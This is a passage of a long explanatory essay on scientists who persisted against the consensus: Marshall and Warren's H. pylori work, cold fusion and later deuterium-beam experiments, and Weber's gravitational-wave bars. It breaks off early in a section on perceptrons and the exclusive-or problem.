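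Officials had grounds for caution. Atwood observes that Lykoudis looked much like a quack, with his testimonials, his political allies and his claim that his ulcer pill also cured colitis. Doctors had done harm with mistaken theories of infection before. Early in the twentieth century, some psychiatrists became convinced that bacteria in the mouth caused insanity and had patients' teeth, tonsils and even colons removed. Other plausible theories of infection have gone unconfirmed. Atwood would have bet in the 1970s that sarcoidosis and Crohn's disease were infectious, but more than thirty years later researchers had found no infectious cause for either.

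Lykoudis's persistence changed nothing mainly because he gave other doctors so little to check. He never saw the bacteria, and when regulators asked him to name them, he suggested one known species after another without making a strong case for any. Michael Phillips, in a letter to *The Lancet* that Gorski quotes, compared him to a retail trader because he served individual patients when he needed to persuade other physicians. Warren's account of the Australian discovery does not mention him. Physicians later accepted his central claim, but on evidence that others had gathered independently.

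### The bacteria in Perth

In June 1979 Warren, a pathologist in Perth, was examining a routine biopsy from an inflamed stomach when he noticed a thin blue line on the surface. Under high magnification he thought it was a mass of bacteria. His colleagues could not see the bacteria until he applied a silver stain. They then doubted that the bacteria mattered and challenged him to find more cases. He eventually found them in about a third of the stomach biopsies he examined. He had better material than earlier pathologists because doctors had begun using flexible endoscopes to take small samples from living patients, which could be preserved immediately.

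Clinicians asked why nobody had described the bacteria before. Several people had, but their reports were little known. Most clinicians also thought any bacteria must have arrived after the stomach became inflamed. Warren could not easily rebut this, because doctors usually took samples beside ulcers, where the inflammation could have other causes. In 1981 Marshall, a trainee gastroenterologist who disliked the research project he had been offered, came to see Warren's work. He agreed to supply samples from stomach lining that looked normal.

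In 1982 they studied 100 consecutive outpatients referred for endoscopy. In an interview, *The Discovery of The Bacterium Behind 5% of All Cancers*, Marshall told Walker that they wanted to know how bacteria could live in a stomach, not what caused ulcers, and that they took their samples well away from any ulcer. According to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, 65 of the patients had gastritis, or inflammation of the stomach lining, and the bacteria were strongly associated with it. The bacteria were also present in every patient with a duodenal ulcer and in 80 per cent of those with a stomach ulcer.

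This pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. If half of all patients carried the bacteria, whether or not they had ulcers, ten ulcer patients would all carry them by chance in only about one in a thousand studies. But it did not show whether the bacteria or the disease came first. The study also included no healthy volunteers, and the bacteria had almost no connection with symptoms other than bad breath and burping.

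Marshall and Warren also needed to grow the bacteria, and their first 34 attempts failed. Technicians treated the plates as routine cultures and threw them out if nothing had grown after 48 hours. The 35th culture stayed in the incubator for five days over Easter 1982, and on Tuesday 13 April it had small transparent colonies of an undescribed species, later named *Helicobacter pylori*. The longer incubation was lucky, but growing the species also depended on recent methods for culturing difficult bacteria. In the 1970s two British researchers, Steer and Colin-Jones, had seen spiral bacteria in 80 per cent of their stomach ulcer samples but failed to culture them.

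### What Marshall's self-infection showed

Marshall could not get the bacteria to infect laboratory mice, rats or pigs, so in 1984 he infected himself. Varsity's *The discovery the world could not stomach* gives the date as 12 June, while the Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling* puts it in July. Upworthy Science's *He Poisoned Himself to Find a Cure for Stomach Ulcers* reports that two tests beforehand had found no *H. pylori* in his stomach. His technician scraped the bacteria from two culture dishes into beef broth, and Marshall drank it. He was soon vomiting every morning, and an endoscopy after ten days showed that his stomach lining was inflamed.

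Popular accounts often say that Marshall gave himself an ulcer. In *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, a short article in a journal of medical ethics, Kao (2000) states that Marshall documented the formation and cure of his stomach ulcers. Warren, who worked with him on the attempt, says that Marshall gave himself "a severe active gastritis". Marshall had expected any ulcer to take years to develop.

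Marshall was trying to satisfy Koch's postulates, the traditional rules for proving that a microbe causes a disease. A researcher must isolate the microbe from a patient, produce the disease with it in a healthy host, and then recover the same microbe from that host. Marshall's result was good evidence that *H. pylori* could inflame a stomach in which tests had found no infection, which counted against the view that the bacteria only colonize stomachs that are already inflamed. But the experiment had one subject and no comparison, and it did not show that the infection lasts, that it leads to ulcers or that antibiotics cure them. A New Zealand researcher named Morris later provided evidence that the infection can last when he infected himself, developed chronic gastritis and took years to get rid of it.

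### From gastritis to relapse

To change how doctors treated ulcers, Marshall and Warren had to compete with drugs that worked. Atwood reports that acid-reducing drugs healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. No antibiotic could improve much on that. But the ulcers typically came back after patients stopped treatment. If bacteria were the underlying cause, patients cleared of the infection should relapse less often.

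In 1986 the Perth group began a double-blind trial to find out, and published it in *The Lancet* in 1988. Every patient received treatment for the ulcer, plus either antibacterial drugs for the infection or a placebo. Neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew which. The researchers examined the patients repeatedly by endoscopy for 12 months and again after seven years. Since both groups had their ulcers treated, a difference in relapse would suggest that the antibacterial drugs had caused it.

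Warren also used the trial to measure how the bacteria affected the stomach lining. He scored four signs of inflammation from 0 to 9 each, for a maximum total of 36. Samples with bacteria usually scored above 20. After the bacteria had gone, most samples scored below 20, many of them only two weeks after treatment. In patients who stayed infected, the inflammation remained much the same for seven years. This comparison is weaker than one between the two treatment groups, because patients who lose an infection may differ in other ways from those who keep it. But if the bacteria were harmless, it is hard to explain why the inflammation subsided so soon after they disappeared.

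Doctors elsewhere ran their own trials. In February 1993 Austrian scientists confirmed that most ulcers are bacterial and that antibiotics can cure them, according to the *New Yorker*'s summary of its profile of Marshall, which BeyondTHC reprinted. A year later the US National Institutes of Health held a conference to assess the evidence. On 9 February 1994 its panel recommended antimicrobial drugs for ulcer patients with *H. pylori*, as The Biomedical Scientist's *Acute gastritis and Nobel Prize* recounts. The panel said only that the infection appeared to play an important contributory role in causing ulcers.

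The caution was reasonable, because the acid researchers were partly right. Marshall told Walker that white blood cells push between the cells of the stomach lining to attack the bacteria. This weakens the lining, and acid then makes the hole. People who make too little acid do not get duodenal ulcers even if they are infected. Some ulcers also have other causes, such as aspirin. About half the world's people carry *H. pylori*, according to *Managing dangerous liaisons* (2026), a review of its role in cancer, and most of them never have an ulcer. Marshall and Warren shared the 2005 Nobel Prize for discovering the bacterium and its role in gastritis and ulcers (Watts, 2005, *Nobel prize is awarded to doctors who discovered H pylori*).

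### How much resistance was there?

In the popular story, the medical profession ridiculed Marshall and Warren for years. Marshall's recollections support some of this. He said gastroenterologists found the idea of a germ causing ulcers "like saying the Earth is flat", and he spoke of an "Acid Mafia". An early rejection left him "very depressed", according to *Delayed gratification*, an article in a student research journal. When he spoke at a Brussels conference on related bacteria, many gastroenterologists scoffed. His manner may not have helped. Walter Peterson, a gastroenterologist who had been sceptical, told Good Morning America (2009) that Marshall "came across as a zealot".

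Atwood had disputed the popular story in a 2004 essay for *Skeptical Inquirer*. He counted papers on the bacterium in PubMed and found that their number grew almost exponentially after 1983. By 1987 researchers in Africa, the Soviet Union, China, Peru and elsewhere had confirmed that the bacterium accompanied gastritis and, less consistently, ulcers. That year an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* called the prospects exciting. Atwood argues that the delay occurred because other groups had to repeat the findings, doctors needed simpler tests for the infection, and somebody had to show that antibiotics were as safe as the existing drugs and worked better.

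The growing number of papers shows that researchers were paying attention to Marshall's idea, but not that they agreed with it. Even those who may have hoped to prove him wrong were not ostracising him by testing it. The history of the 1984 *Lancet* paper shows both the resistance and its limits. The editors wanted to publish the paper but could not find reviewers who believed it. Martin Skirrow, who had chaired the Brussels conference, had the work repeated in his own laboratory and got similar results. He told the journal, which soon published the paper unaltered.

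Marshall and Atwood were also partly describing different people. The gastroenterologists at Brussels mostly scoffed, while the microbiologists there started projects to look for the bacteria. Gastroenterologists had more reason to doubt the new theory because they already had an effective ulcer treatment to defend, whereas microbiologists had a new species to study.

The dates fit Atwood's explanation well up to 1988. A trial that began in 1986 and followed patients for a year was published in 1988, so there was little delay. The six years between then and the NIH recommendation are harder to explain. Other groups needed some of that time to repeat the trials, but practising doctors may also have been slow to give up familiar drugs. In any case, Marshall and Warren did not have to persist alone for long. Warren worked almost without support from 1979 to 1981, and both men met widespread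 disbelief for a few years after that. By 1987 so many groups were studying the bacterium that the work was no longer a minority programme, though most doctors had not yet changed their treatment.

### Why the dispute ended quickly

The NIH recommendation came eleven years after the first letters to *The Lancet* in 1983, while drift took more than fifty years from Wegener's first lecture to gain general acceptance. Marshall and Warren were not obviously more determined than Wegener or Lykoudis, but they could test their claim with the equipment of an ordinary hospital.

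Growing the organism made the largest difference. It let Skirrow's laboratory look for the same species and Marshall swallow a known dose of it, whereas Lykoudis could only report that his patients got better. Doctors also already had antibiotics, so testing the theory didn't require a new drug. Ulcers were common enough that researchers could find patients easily, and most patients whose infection was left untreated relapsed within a year, so a trial could count relapses in that time. If ulcers had taken twenty years to return, the theory might have remained in dispute into the twenty-first century.

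Sceptics could run these tests themselves, without taking Marshall's word or liking his manner. Peterson, who had thought Marshall a zealot, later wrote a chapter with him about *H. pylori* infections in Dallas. It was for a book Marshall edited on the bacterium's discoverers.

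## Cold fusion and Weber's gravitational waves: effects that others could not reproduce

Sceptics could grow Marshall and Warren's bacterium in their own laboratories. The cold fusion experiment looked even easier to repeat, because it needed little more than a jar of heavy water, two electrodes and a power supply. But most laboratories that repeated it saw nothing unusual, and the rest could not produce their results reliably. Twenty years earlier, the American physicist Joseph Weber had announced that he had detected gravitational waves, and no other group could confirm it. Gravitational waves turned out to exist, which makes his persistence harder to judge.

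### The 1989 claim

Fleischmann and Pons ran a current through heavy water, in which deuterium takes the place of ordinary hydrogen. The current split the water, and deuterium passed into the negative electrode, a piece of palladium, which absorbs hydrogen readily. They ran their cells for weeks at a time and reported bursts of heat lasting several days, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, a 2023 defence of the field by a member of one of its research teams. The heat seemed to exceed both the electrical power going in and any energy that chemical reactions could supply. Fleischmann and Pons concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

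They reached this conclusion by elimination. A nuclear reaction releases 1 to 10 million electronvolts and a chemical one about 1 electronvolt, as Greco (2021) notes in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, so a large enough surplus of heat would rule out chemistry. But nobody measures a surplus directly. In a cell that lets its gases escape, an experimenter calculates it as

excess power = k(T_cell − T_bath) − I(V − 1.54)

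The first term is the heat leaving the cell. The experimenter measures how much warmer the cell is than the water bath around it and converts the difference to watts with a constant *k*, found by warming the cell with an ordinary heater. The second term is the heat that the current *I* should produce at voltage *V*. Splitting heavy water uses about 1.54 of those volts, and the escaping gases carry that energy away.

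Suppose 0.8 amperes flow at 5 volts. The supply delivers 4 watts, the gases remove 1.23 watts, and the cell should give off 2.77 watts. If the deuterium and oxygen recombine inside the cell, they return the 1.23 watts as heat, and the experimenter records an excess of 44 per cent without any nuclear reaction. A sealed cell designed to recombine all the gas avoids this error. Fleischmann and Pons said that some of their cells gave off more than the full input power, which recombination cannot explain but an error in *k* could. The constant may drift as the water level falls over several weeks, or the thermometer may sit in a warm spot in a badly stirred cell.

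### The missing neutrons

Deuterium nuclei normally fuse in one of two ways, which are about equally common. One produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV). The other produces tritium and a proton and releases 4.03 MeV, so the average release is 3.65 MeV per fusion.

One watt is 6.24 × 10¹² MeV per second, so producing it takes about 1.7 × 10¹² fusions per second. Half of them release a neutron, which makes roughly 850 billion neutrons per second. At one metre, almost 7 million of these would cross each square centimetre every second, and an unshielded person would receive a fatal dose within hours. The Breakthrough Institute quotes a Caltech physicist as saying that Fleischmann and Pons would "both be dead" if their claim were true.

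Defenders answer that fusion inside a metal may follow a different path. A third reaction, extremely rare in ordinary fusion, turns two deuterium nuclei into helium-4 and a gamma ray and releases 23.9 MeV. If the metal lattice could absorb this energy as vibration, the cell would get hot and emit hardly any radiation. The Breakthrough Institute compares this to a marble that falls quietly into a glass of water instead of hitting an empty glass with a thud. It also cites the Mössbauer effect, in which a whole crystal takes up the recoil when one of its nuclei emits a gamma ray.

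The Mössbauer effect, though real, gives this idea little support. In iron, the best-known case, the crystal suppresses a recoil energy of about 0.002 electronvolts, and the nucleus still emits a gamma ray. The lattice in a cold fusion cell would have to absorb about ten billion times as much energy and leave no gamma ray. Defenders point out that no conservation law forbids this, but nobody has demonstrated it.

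Fleischmann and Pons at first offered evidence of neutrons. Water emits a gamma ray of 2.2 MeV when it captures a neutron, and their draft paper showed a gamma-ray peak at about 2.5 MeV. After someone pointed out the discrepancy at a seminar, the published version showed the peak at 2.2 MeV. Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected that the peak was only half as wide as it should have been with that detector, and that it lacked a feature that real gamma rays produce. Fleischmann and Pons then published the full spectrum with the peak back at 2.5 MeV and said it pointed to an unexplained nuclear reaction. The MIT group thought the true value was nearer 2.8 MeV and attributed the peak to the instrument. Even The Breakthrough Institute's defence calls the episode sloppy.

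### Failed replications and two government reviews

Many of the people who failed to reproduce cold fusion had started out hopeful. Hans-Stephan Bosch, a German fusion physicist, said in *Cold fusion remains elusive* (Greshko, 2019) that "everybody jumped on this topic". His group found nothing, published its result and dropped the subject. At an American Physical Society meeting in early May 1989, eight of the nine main speakers declared cold fusion dead.

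Sandia National Laboratories ran Utah-type cells for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons, according to a June 1989 summary for the Department of Energy. Its researchers also took part in a search for helium in used electrodes, including some from Texas A&M University, and found none. They occasionally recorded apparent neutrons, singly and in bursts, but traced them to false alarms that a group with less careful checks might have reported as a discovery.

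The Department of Energy had asked a panel of more than twenty scientists to assess the claim. In a draft report that summer, the panel called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive" and advised against special programmes or research centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*. The panel still supported funding for individual peer-reviewed experiments, according to a later department report reproduced in the forum thread *Is Avoiding the Central Issue Dishonest?* In March 1990 department staff agreed with the panel's scepticism in a memo, *Approval of Department's Response to the Energy Research Advisory Board's Report*.

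Four American and Canadian scientists who reviewed the Utah work itself found evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*. Defenders can fairly cite this review against anyone who says that outsiders never saw signs of the heat, but not as proof of fusion.

In late 2003 a group of cold fusion researchers asked the department to look again, according to its *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004). Two thirds of the 18 reviewers found the evidence for nuclear reactions unconvincing, but almost all of them thought some aspects deserved further research, according to Resilience's *Evidence on Cold Fusion Remains Inconclusive, New Review Finds* (2004). Many complained of poor experimental design and documentation. Scientific American's *Back to Square One* describes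 the outcome as a repeat of 1989, although advocates had hoped the review would vindicate the field. The researchers had built better heat-measuring instruments in those fifteen years, but they still had no experiment that a sceptic could repeat at will.

### How the work went on

The believers renamed the subject low-energy nuclear reactions (LENR), held their own conferences and published their own journals. The historian David Kaiser told Greshko that they formed "a kind of shadow community". Physics Today's *DOE warms to cold fusion* reported that about 150 people attended the tenth international conference in 2003, and that perhaps several hundred worked on the subject worldwide, most of them outside the United States.

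The Japanese government ran a cold fusion research programme in the 1990s, and Fleischmann and Pons moved to a laboratory in the south of France funded by Toyota. The laboratory closed in 1998 without producing an experiment that other groups could repeat. In the United States, three Navy laboratories and scientists at NASA worked on the subject. The physicist David Nagel, a division superintendent at one of the Navy laboratories, was asked to look into the claim the day after the press conference. He was still explaining the case for low-energy nuclear reactions (LENR) in an interview with Ventura (2026), in *Cold Fusion & LENR*.

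Others spent much of their careers on cold fusion. The electrochemist Michael McKubre worked on it until late in life and died in August 2025, according to ISCMNS, the field's own scientific society. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, gave up his fellowship of the American Physical Society after its journals rejected his papers on the subject. He complained of an enormous "pressure for conformity".

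Defenders had an explanation for most of the failures, and some of the explanations were good. The physicist Steven Jones and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Los Alamos had reported bursts of neutrons from titanium in deuterium gas. A team from Yale and Brookhaven could not reproduce them, and Jones replied that the team had not run its experiment for long enough. The Breakthrough Institute adds that the team had left the oxide layer on all but one of its titanium samples, which would have kept most of the deuterium out. If so, the Yale and Brookhaven result is weak evidence against Jones's claim.

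However, Jones's group later withdrew the claim after another failed replication and blamed a faulty detector. The Breakthrough Institute disputes that explanation too, because the control experiments had shown no such bursts. Almost ten years later, Jones published new neutron results that he considered sound. Anyone who accepts all these explanations has to dismiss even a failure that the original researchers accepted.

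Another common explanation is that the palladium held too little deuterium. Proponents say that the heat appears only when there are at least 0.875 deuterium atoms for each palladium atom, whereas the metal normally takes up about 0.7. The claim is useful because others can check it, although few experiments reach that ratio. Sandia reported in 1989 that it had loaded palladium to 0.9 with a plasma and seen no neutrons or charged particles. A defender could reply that this was not a long test for heat in an electrolytic cell.

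The central claim also shifted. The Breakthrough Institute now calls excess heat ambiguous and relies more on particles, new elements and unusual isotope ratios. It concedes that these results form a "confusingly disparate set", with different experiments reporting different particles at different energies. Either a real but poorly understood effect or a collection of unrelated errors could produce such results. Critics had already classed cold fusion as what the chemist Irving Langmuir called pathological science.

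### The Google programme

Matt Trevithick, a programme manager at Google, had worked in 2004 and 2005 for a company that helped with LENR research. It bothered him that scientists had settled the matter within months, because "nothing in science is decided that quickly". In April 2015 he invited a group of researchers to Google's campus. Most of them barely knew one another and had to guess why they were there.

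The group grew to about 30 scientists at several institutions. In *The Thunderbird Reactor*, Berlinguette recalls that they planned to keep a low profile and check one another's work closely before publishing. They also agreed in advance to publish everything, including failures. They chose three experiments, each based on a claim by proponents.

Google-funded scientists first tried packing palladium with deuterium and looking for heat. Researchers usually measured the loading by tracking the metal's electrical resistance, but the group found errors in this method and instead used X-rays to measure how much the metal had swollen. They passed the 0.875 loading threshold only twice in several dozen tests, according to Physics World's *'Cold case' of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019).

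The second experiment tested claims, made by Italian researchers since the 1990s, that certain metal powders give off excess heat when warmed in hydrogen. Standard instruments could easily give misleading readings at the necessary temperatures and pressures, so Berlinguette and his students built four very precise calorimeters. None of their 420 trials clearly produced excess heat.

In the third, a team under Thomas Schenkel at Berkeley Lab drove deuterium into palladium with a pulsed plasma, as researchers at Los Alamos had done in the 1990s. The Los Alamos researchers had reported tritium, but Schenkel's team ran its experiment for weeks at a time and found no excess of it.

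If the powder effect occurred in even 1 per cent of trials, 420 failures in a row would happen only about one time in seventy, so the programme came close to ruling out any frequent effect large enough for the calorimeters to register. The palladium tests provide much less evidence about what happens above the loading threshold, because so few samples reached it. Berlinguette and his colleagues were therefore right to leave the question formally open, although they had tested the 1989 claim fairly and found no evidence for it.

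The programme still produced nine or ten peer-reviewed papers by mid-2019, depending on the count, and three preprints. Work on how hydrogen enters palladium also helped Berlinguette's laboratory develop a reactor for ordinary chemistry. In Schenkel's experiment, fusion was extremely rare but occurred 100 to 160 times more often than his team had predicted. "I'd like to poke into that," he told Greshko, and much of the later research grew out of this kind of beam experiment.

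### Two experiments with deuterium beams

In August 2025 *Nature* published *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target*, by Kuo-Yi Chen, Berlinguette and colleagues. Their bench-top machine, the Thunderbird Reactor, fires deuterium ions from a plasma into one side of a palladium target. The number of neutrons rises as deuterium builds up in the metal, then levels off. When the researchers switched on an electrochemical cell that fed in more deuterium from the other side, the fusion rate rose by a further 15 per cent. The preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, gives an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

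The likely explanation is that with more deuterium in the target, each incoming ion is more likely to hit some. According to the University of British Columbia's statement *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025), one volt in the cell packed in as much deuterium as a pressure of 800 atmospheres would. Nature Asia reported that the reactor produced about a billionth of a watt from fusion for 15 watts of input. By the arithmetic used above for one watt, a billionth of a watt corresponds to about 850 neutrons per second, and electrolysis accounted for only about a hundred of them.

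The second paper came from Schenkel's group at Berkeley Lab and colleagues at the University of California, Davis. It reports the foil experiment described earlier, in which some fusion rates came out about a quintillion times higher than theory predicts for nuclei outside a material. Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues posted a preprint, *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, in December 2025, and *Nature Communications* published the paper on 18 July 2026.

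The figure is so large because the predicted rate falls steeply as the collision energy drops. Slow nuclei can fuse only by quantum tunnelling through their electrical repulsion. For two bare deuterium nuclei, the probability is roughly proportional to e^(−31.4/√E), where *E* is the collision energy in kiloelectronvolts (keV). Over the range the researchers covered, from 6.5 down to 0.25 keV, this probability falls by a factor of about 10²². The measured yield fell at first but levelled off below 2.5 keV, so its ratio to the prediction became enormous.

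Electrons in the metal can explain part of this. They partly cancel the repulsion between the nuclei, which has the same effect as adding energy to the collision. Karahadian and colleagues estimated this extra energy at 0.8 keV for palladium loaded by the beam alone and 1.7 keV when electrolysis added more deuterium. For titanium the values were 0.3 and 0.9 keV. Adding a constant energy fits the data above 2.5 keV but not below it. The researchers suggest that the effect may vary with depth in the foil, or that an unknown nuclear resonance may exist at low energy, but they have not settled the cause.

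The 2025 experiment and the foil experiment both relied on a beam, so neither confirms the 1989 heat claim. The 2025 experiment did not measure heat. When Karahadian and colleagues turned the beam off and left the electrolysis running, the proton signal fell to the background level. Foils without electrolysis also showed enhancements close to a quintillion, so enhancements of that size do not depend on electrochemistry.

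Both groups detected fusion in palladium by its ordinary products, neutrons in one case and neutrons and protons in the other. Fusion in a metal can therefore produce the normal radiation, so anyone who attributes the heat in the 1989 cells to fusion has to explain why those cells did not produce it.

Defenders are more hopeful. They argue that the surroundings clearly affect nuclear reactions, more than many physicists had expected, and that this makes other effects in metals more plausible. The results do weaken any blanket claim that chemistry can never influence fusion. But making a beam-driven reaction somewhat more frequent is far from making a cell that heats itself. UBC's researchers made the same distinction in *35 years after the original claim of "cold fusion"* (2025), where they presented their machine as a "reference experiment" that others can repeat and said that it does not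 imply a path to energy production.

Berkeley Lab has since offered to license a method that replaces the beam with alpha particles from a radioactive source, and describes it as a way to generate radiation and heat at ordinary temperatures (Berkeley Lab, 2026). This method also needs fast particles to set off the fusion, and it emits the usual protons and neutrons.

### Did a reputation trap prevent a fair test?

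Price argues that cheap energy would be so valuable that wrongly ignoring a real effect would be a far worse mistake than checking a false one. If scientists still stayed away because of the stigma that he calls a "reputation trap", an outsider can infer very little from most physicists' silence after 1990.

The Google group's behaviour gives this some support. They kept the work so quiet that some members of Berlinguette's own research group did not know about it, according to Physics World. Berlinguette says that ordinary funding gives scientists few chances to take such risks, and that Google provided a safe environment. Such a trap can also lower the quality of the research that continues. If sceptics leave a field and believers stay, fewer people will look hard for errors in a positive result.

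But the Google group did check, with ample money and no wish to see the claim fail, and found no sign of cold fusion. Dozens of laboratories had already looked in 1989, before there was any stigma to fear. The trap may explain why few people worked on cold fusion later, but not why those early groups failed to find it.

The trap has also weakened. Berlinguette's laboratory received Canadian federal money between 2020 and 2022, and the US Department of Energy announced eight awards in 2023. Two leading journals have now published related experiments. If the trap kept good evidence from appearing, such evidence should become more common in the next few years.

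### Joseph Weber's bars

General relativity predicts that violently accelerating masses send out gravitational waves, which alternately stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In the 1960s most physicists thought the effect far too small to measure. Weber, at the University of Maryland, tried anyway. He hung aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne in vacuum chambers and glued crystals around their middles to turn tiny vibrations into voltages. A passing wave with a frequency of about 1,660 hertz would make a cylinder resonate.

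Heat also makes a cylinder vibrate, so a single spike in one detector is not evidence of a gravitational wave. Weber therefore set up a second cylinder about 1,000 kilometres away, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and looked for spikes that occurred in both at once. Some of these would be accidental. If each cylinder spikes 100 times a day at random, the two will spike within half a second of each other about once every nine days. To measure the accidental rate, an experimenter can shift one record in time and count the coincidences again. Real waves should produce extra coincidences only when the records are not shifted.

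In 1969 Weber announced that he had found such an excess, and a year later he reported that the signals seemed to come from the centre of the Galaxy. Many physicists took him seriously, and groups in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union built their own bars.

Astrophysicists soon objected that waves as strong as Weber reported, if they came from the centre of the Galaxy, would require it to turn roughly a thousand times the Sun's mass into gravitational waves every year. At that rate a galaxy of 100 billion solar masses would last only 100 million years, about a hundredth of the Galaxy's actual age. The objection was serious but not decisive, because the source might have been closer, or active only recently.

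The other groups saw no excess, and critics began to identify mistakes in Weber's analysis. David Douglass of the University of Rochester found an error in Weber's computer program that had created false coincidences. Weber had also reported an excess of coincidences between his own bar and Douglass's, but one laboratory had recorded its data in Greenwich time and the other in American eastern time, so the "simultaneous" spikes had occurred about four hours apart.

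Richard Garwin of IBM raised a third objection. Weber had to choose how high a spike must be before it counted, and Garwin argued that Weber could obtain an excess from pure noise by trying different thresholds and keeping the best. If noise passes a test 5 per cent of the time, someone who tries twenty independent settings has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one pass from noise alone. Garwin and his colleague James Levine had also built a bar and found nothing. Garwin confronted Weber with the errors at a conference in 1974, and by the following year almost nobody outside Weber's group believed the claim.

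Weber admitted some mistakes but insisted that they did not account for his signals. In the 1980s he proposed a new theory in which his bars were vastly more sensitive than other physicists calculated. He and colleagues in Rome reported signals around the time of the 1987 supernova, but few physicists accepted the claim. His government funding eventually ended, but he kept his detectors running until he died in 2000.

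### What convinced the physicists

The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the scientists during the dispute, thinks that experiments alone could not have ended it. In *Changing Order* (1985) he describes a circular problem, the experimenters' regress. Physicists can tell that a detector works if it detects the waves that reach the Earth, but they need a working detector to find out whether any do. Weber's supporters and opponents could therefore each say that the other side's detectors were faulty.

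Weber's critics calibrated their bars by feeding in known electrical pulses and checking how many they could recover. Their preferred method of analysis recovered more than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might not resemble those pulses. Collins argues that by insisting on calibration, the critics already assumed part of what was in dispute, and that Garwin's forceful campaign helped to close a debate that the data had not settled.

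The physicist and historian Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). Working from the published record, he argued that physicists rejected Weber's claim for good reasons. The rival groups had used different bars and exchanged data. Some had also analyzed their results with Weber's own method, in case he was right about the shape of the pulses, and still found nothing.

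Franklin explains the outcome better, because several of Weber's errors had nothing to do with what makes a good detector. Physicists could see that two recordings used different time zones without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, and the coincidences Weber reported between them showed that his method could find a signal where there was none. This breaks the circle, at least for his evidence. Collins is more persuasive about the first few years, when a physicist who saw nothing could not be sure whose apparatus was at fault. The two narrowed their differences in a joint chapter published in 2016.

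Cold fusion researchers have a milder version of the same problem. They can calibrate a calorimeter with an ordinary heater, but nobody can supply a sample known to produce cold fusion, so a proponent can always say that a failed experiment used the wrong palladium.

### What Weber got right

On 14 September 2015, the two LIGO detectors, in Louisiana and Washington State, recorded gravitational waves from a pair of merging black holes. This was the first direct detection that physicists accepted. Each detector uses laser light to compare the lengths of two perpendicular 4-kilometre arms. The wave changed lengths by about one part in 10²¹. Weber's bars could register changes of about one part in 10¹⁶, so the signal was about 100,000 times too weak for them. Most of it also lay below 250 hertz, far from the frequency at which the bars rang.

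LIGO did not vindicate Weber's central claim that his own bars had detected gravitational waves. If anything, its results count against him, since waves as strong as those he reported would stand out clearly in such a sensitive instrument. No one has confirmed the source he proposed at the centre of the Galaxy or his later theory of how bars respond. Weber was not alone in claiming that gravitational waves exist, because Einstein had predicted them in 1916 and most of Weber's critics expected them to exist.

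Weber's general aim was to make gravitational waves observable, and physicists now observe them routinely. He helped bring this about. His announcement drew other experimenters into the subject, and Rainer Weiss, one of LIGO's founders, worked out his plan for a laser detector after students at MIT asked him about Weber's experiments.

Weber's reputation has partly recovered too. Physicists now widely credit him with founding the experimental search for gravitational waves, although they still reject his results. His widow, the astronomer Virginia Trimble, was in the audience when the LIGO team announced its discovery in February 2016.

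Weber did nearly all the work that earned him this credit before 1975, while other physicists were still testing his claim. The 25 years he then spent persisting against the field added little to the search. The teams that detected gravitational waves used better instruments and had long since stopped relying on his data.

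## Neural networks and Cyc: two long bets inside AI research

Weber and the cold fusion researchers said they had already observed something, so other laboratories could look for it. Two groups of artificial intelligence researchers instead claimed that their methods would produce intelligent machines once developed far enough. A poor result today doesn't refute that kind of claim. Supporters of neural networks began their work in the 1950s, and most of the field accepted the approach only after 2012. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent almost forty years on Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, and never reached his goal.

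### The perceptron and the exclusive-or problem

A neural network consists of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Researchers show it examples with the right answers instead of programming it with rules. An algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets an example wrong, as the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. The rival approach, symbolic AI, represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules.

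In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold *θ*. With two inputs, the rule is

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, otherwise 0

If the perceptron outputs 0 when it should output 1, the learning procedure raises the weights on the active inputs and lowers the threshold. For the opposite mistake, it does the reverse. If a set of weights that can do the task exists, the procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

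For some tasks no such weights exist. The best-known is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A perceptron would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so θ is zero or more.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

The second and third conditions together make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ and the fourth condition fails. IISc's *The Perceptron* shows the same thing with a picture. The four input pairs are the corners of a square, a perceptron can only divide them with a straight line, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

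Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology went much further in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Rosenblatt's machines had a layer of fixed detectors between the image and the adjustable weights, and adding a detector for "both inputs are 1" lets such a machine compute exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert asked how much of an image the detectors must cover. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one detector covers every point in the image. They also proved that no fixed number of points per detector is enough to tell whether a figure is in one piece for images of every size.

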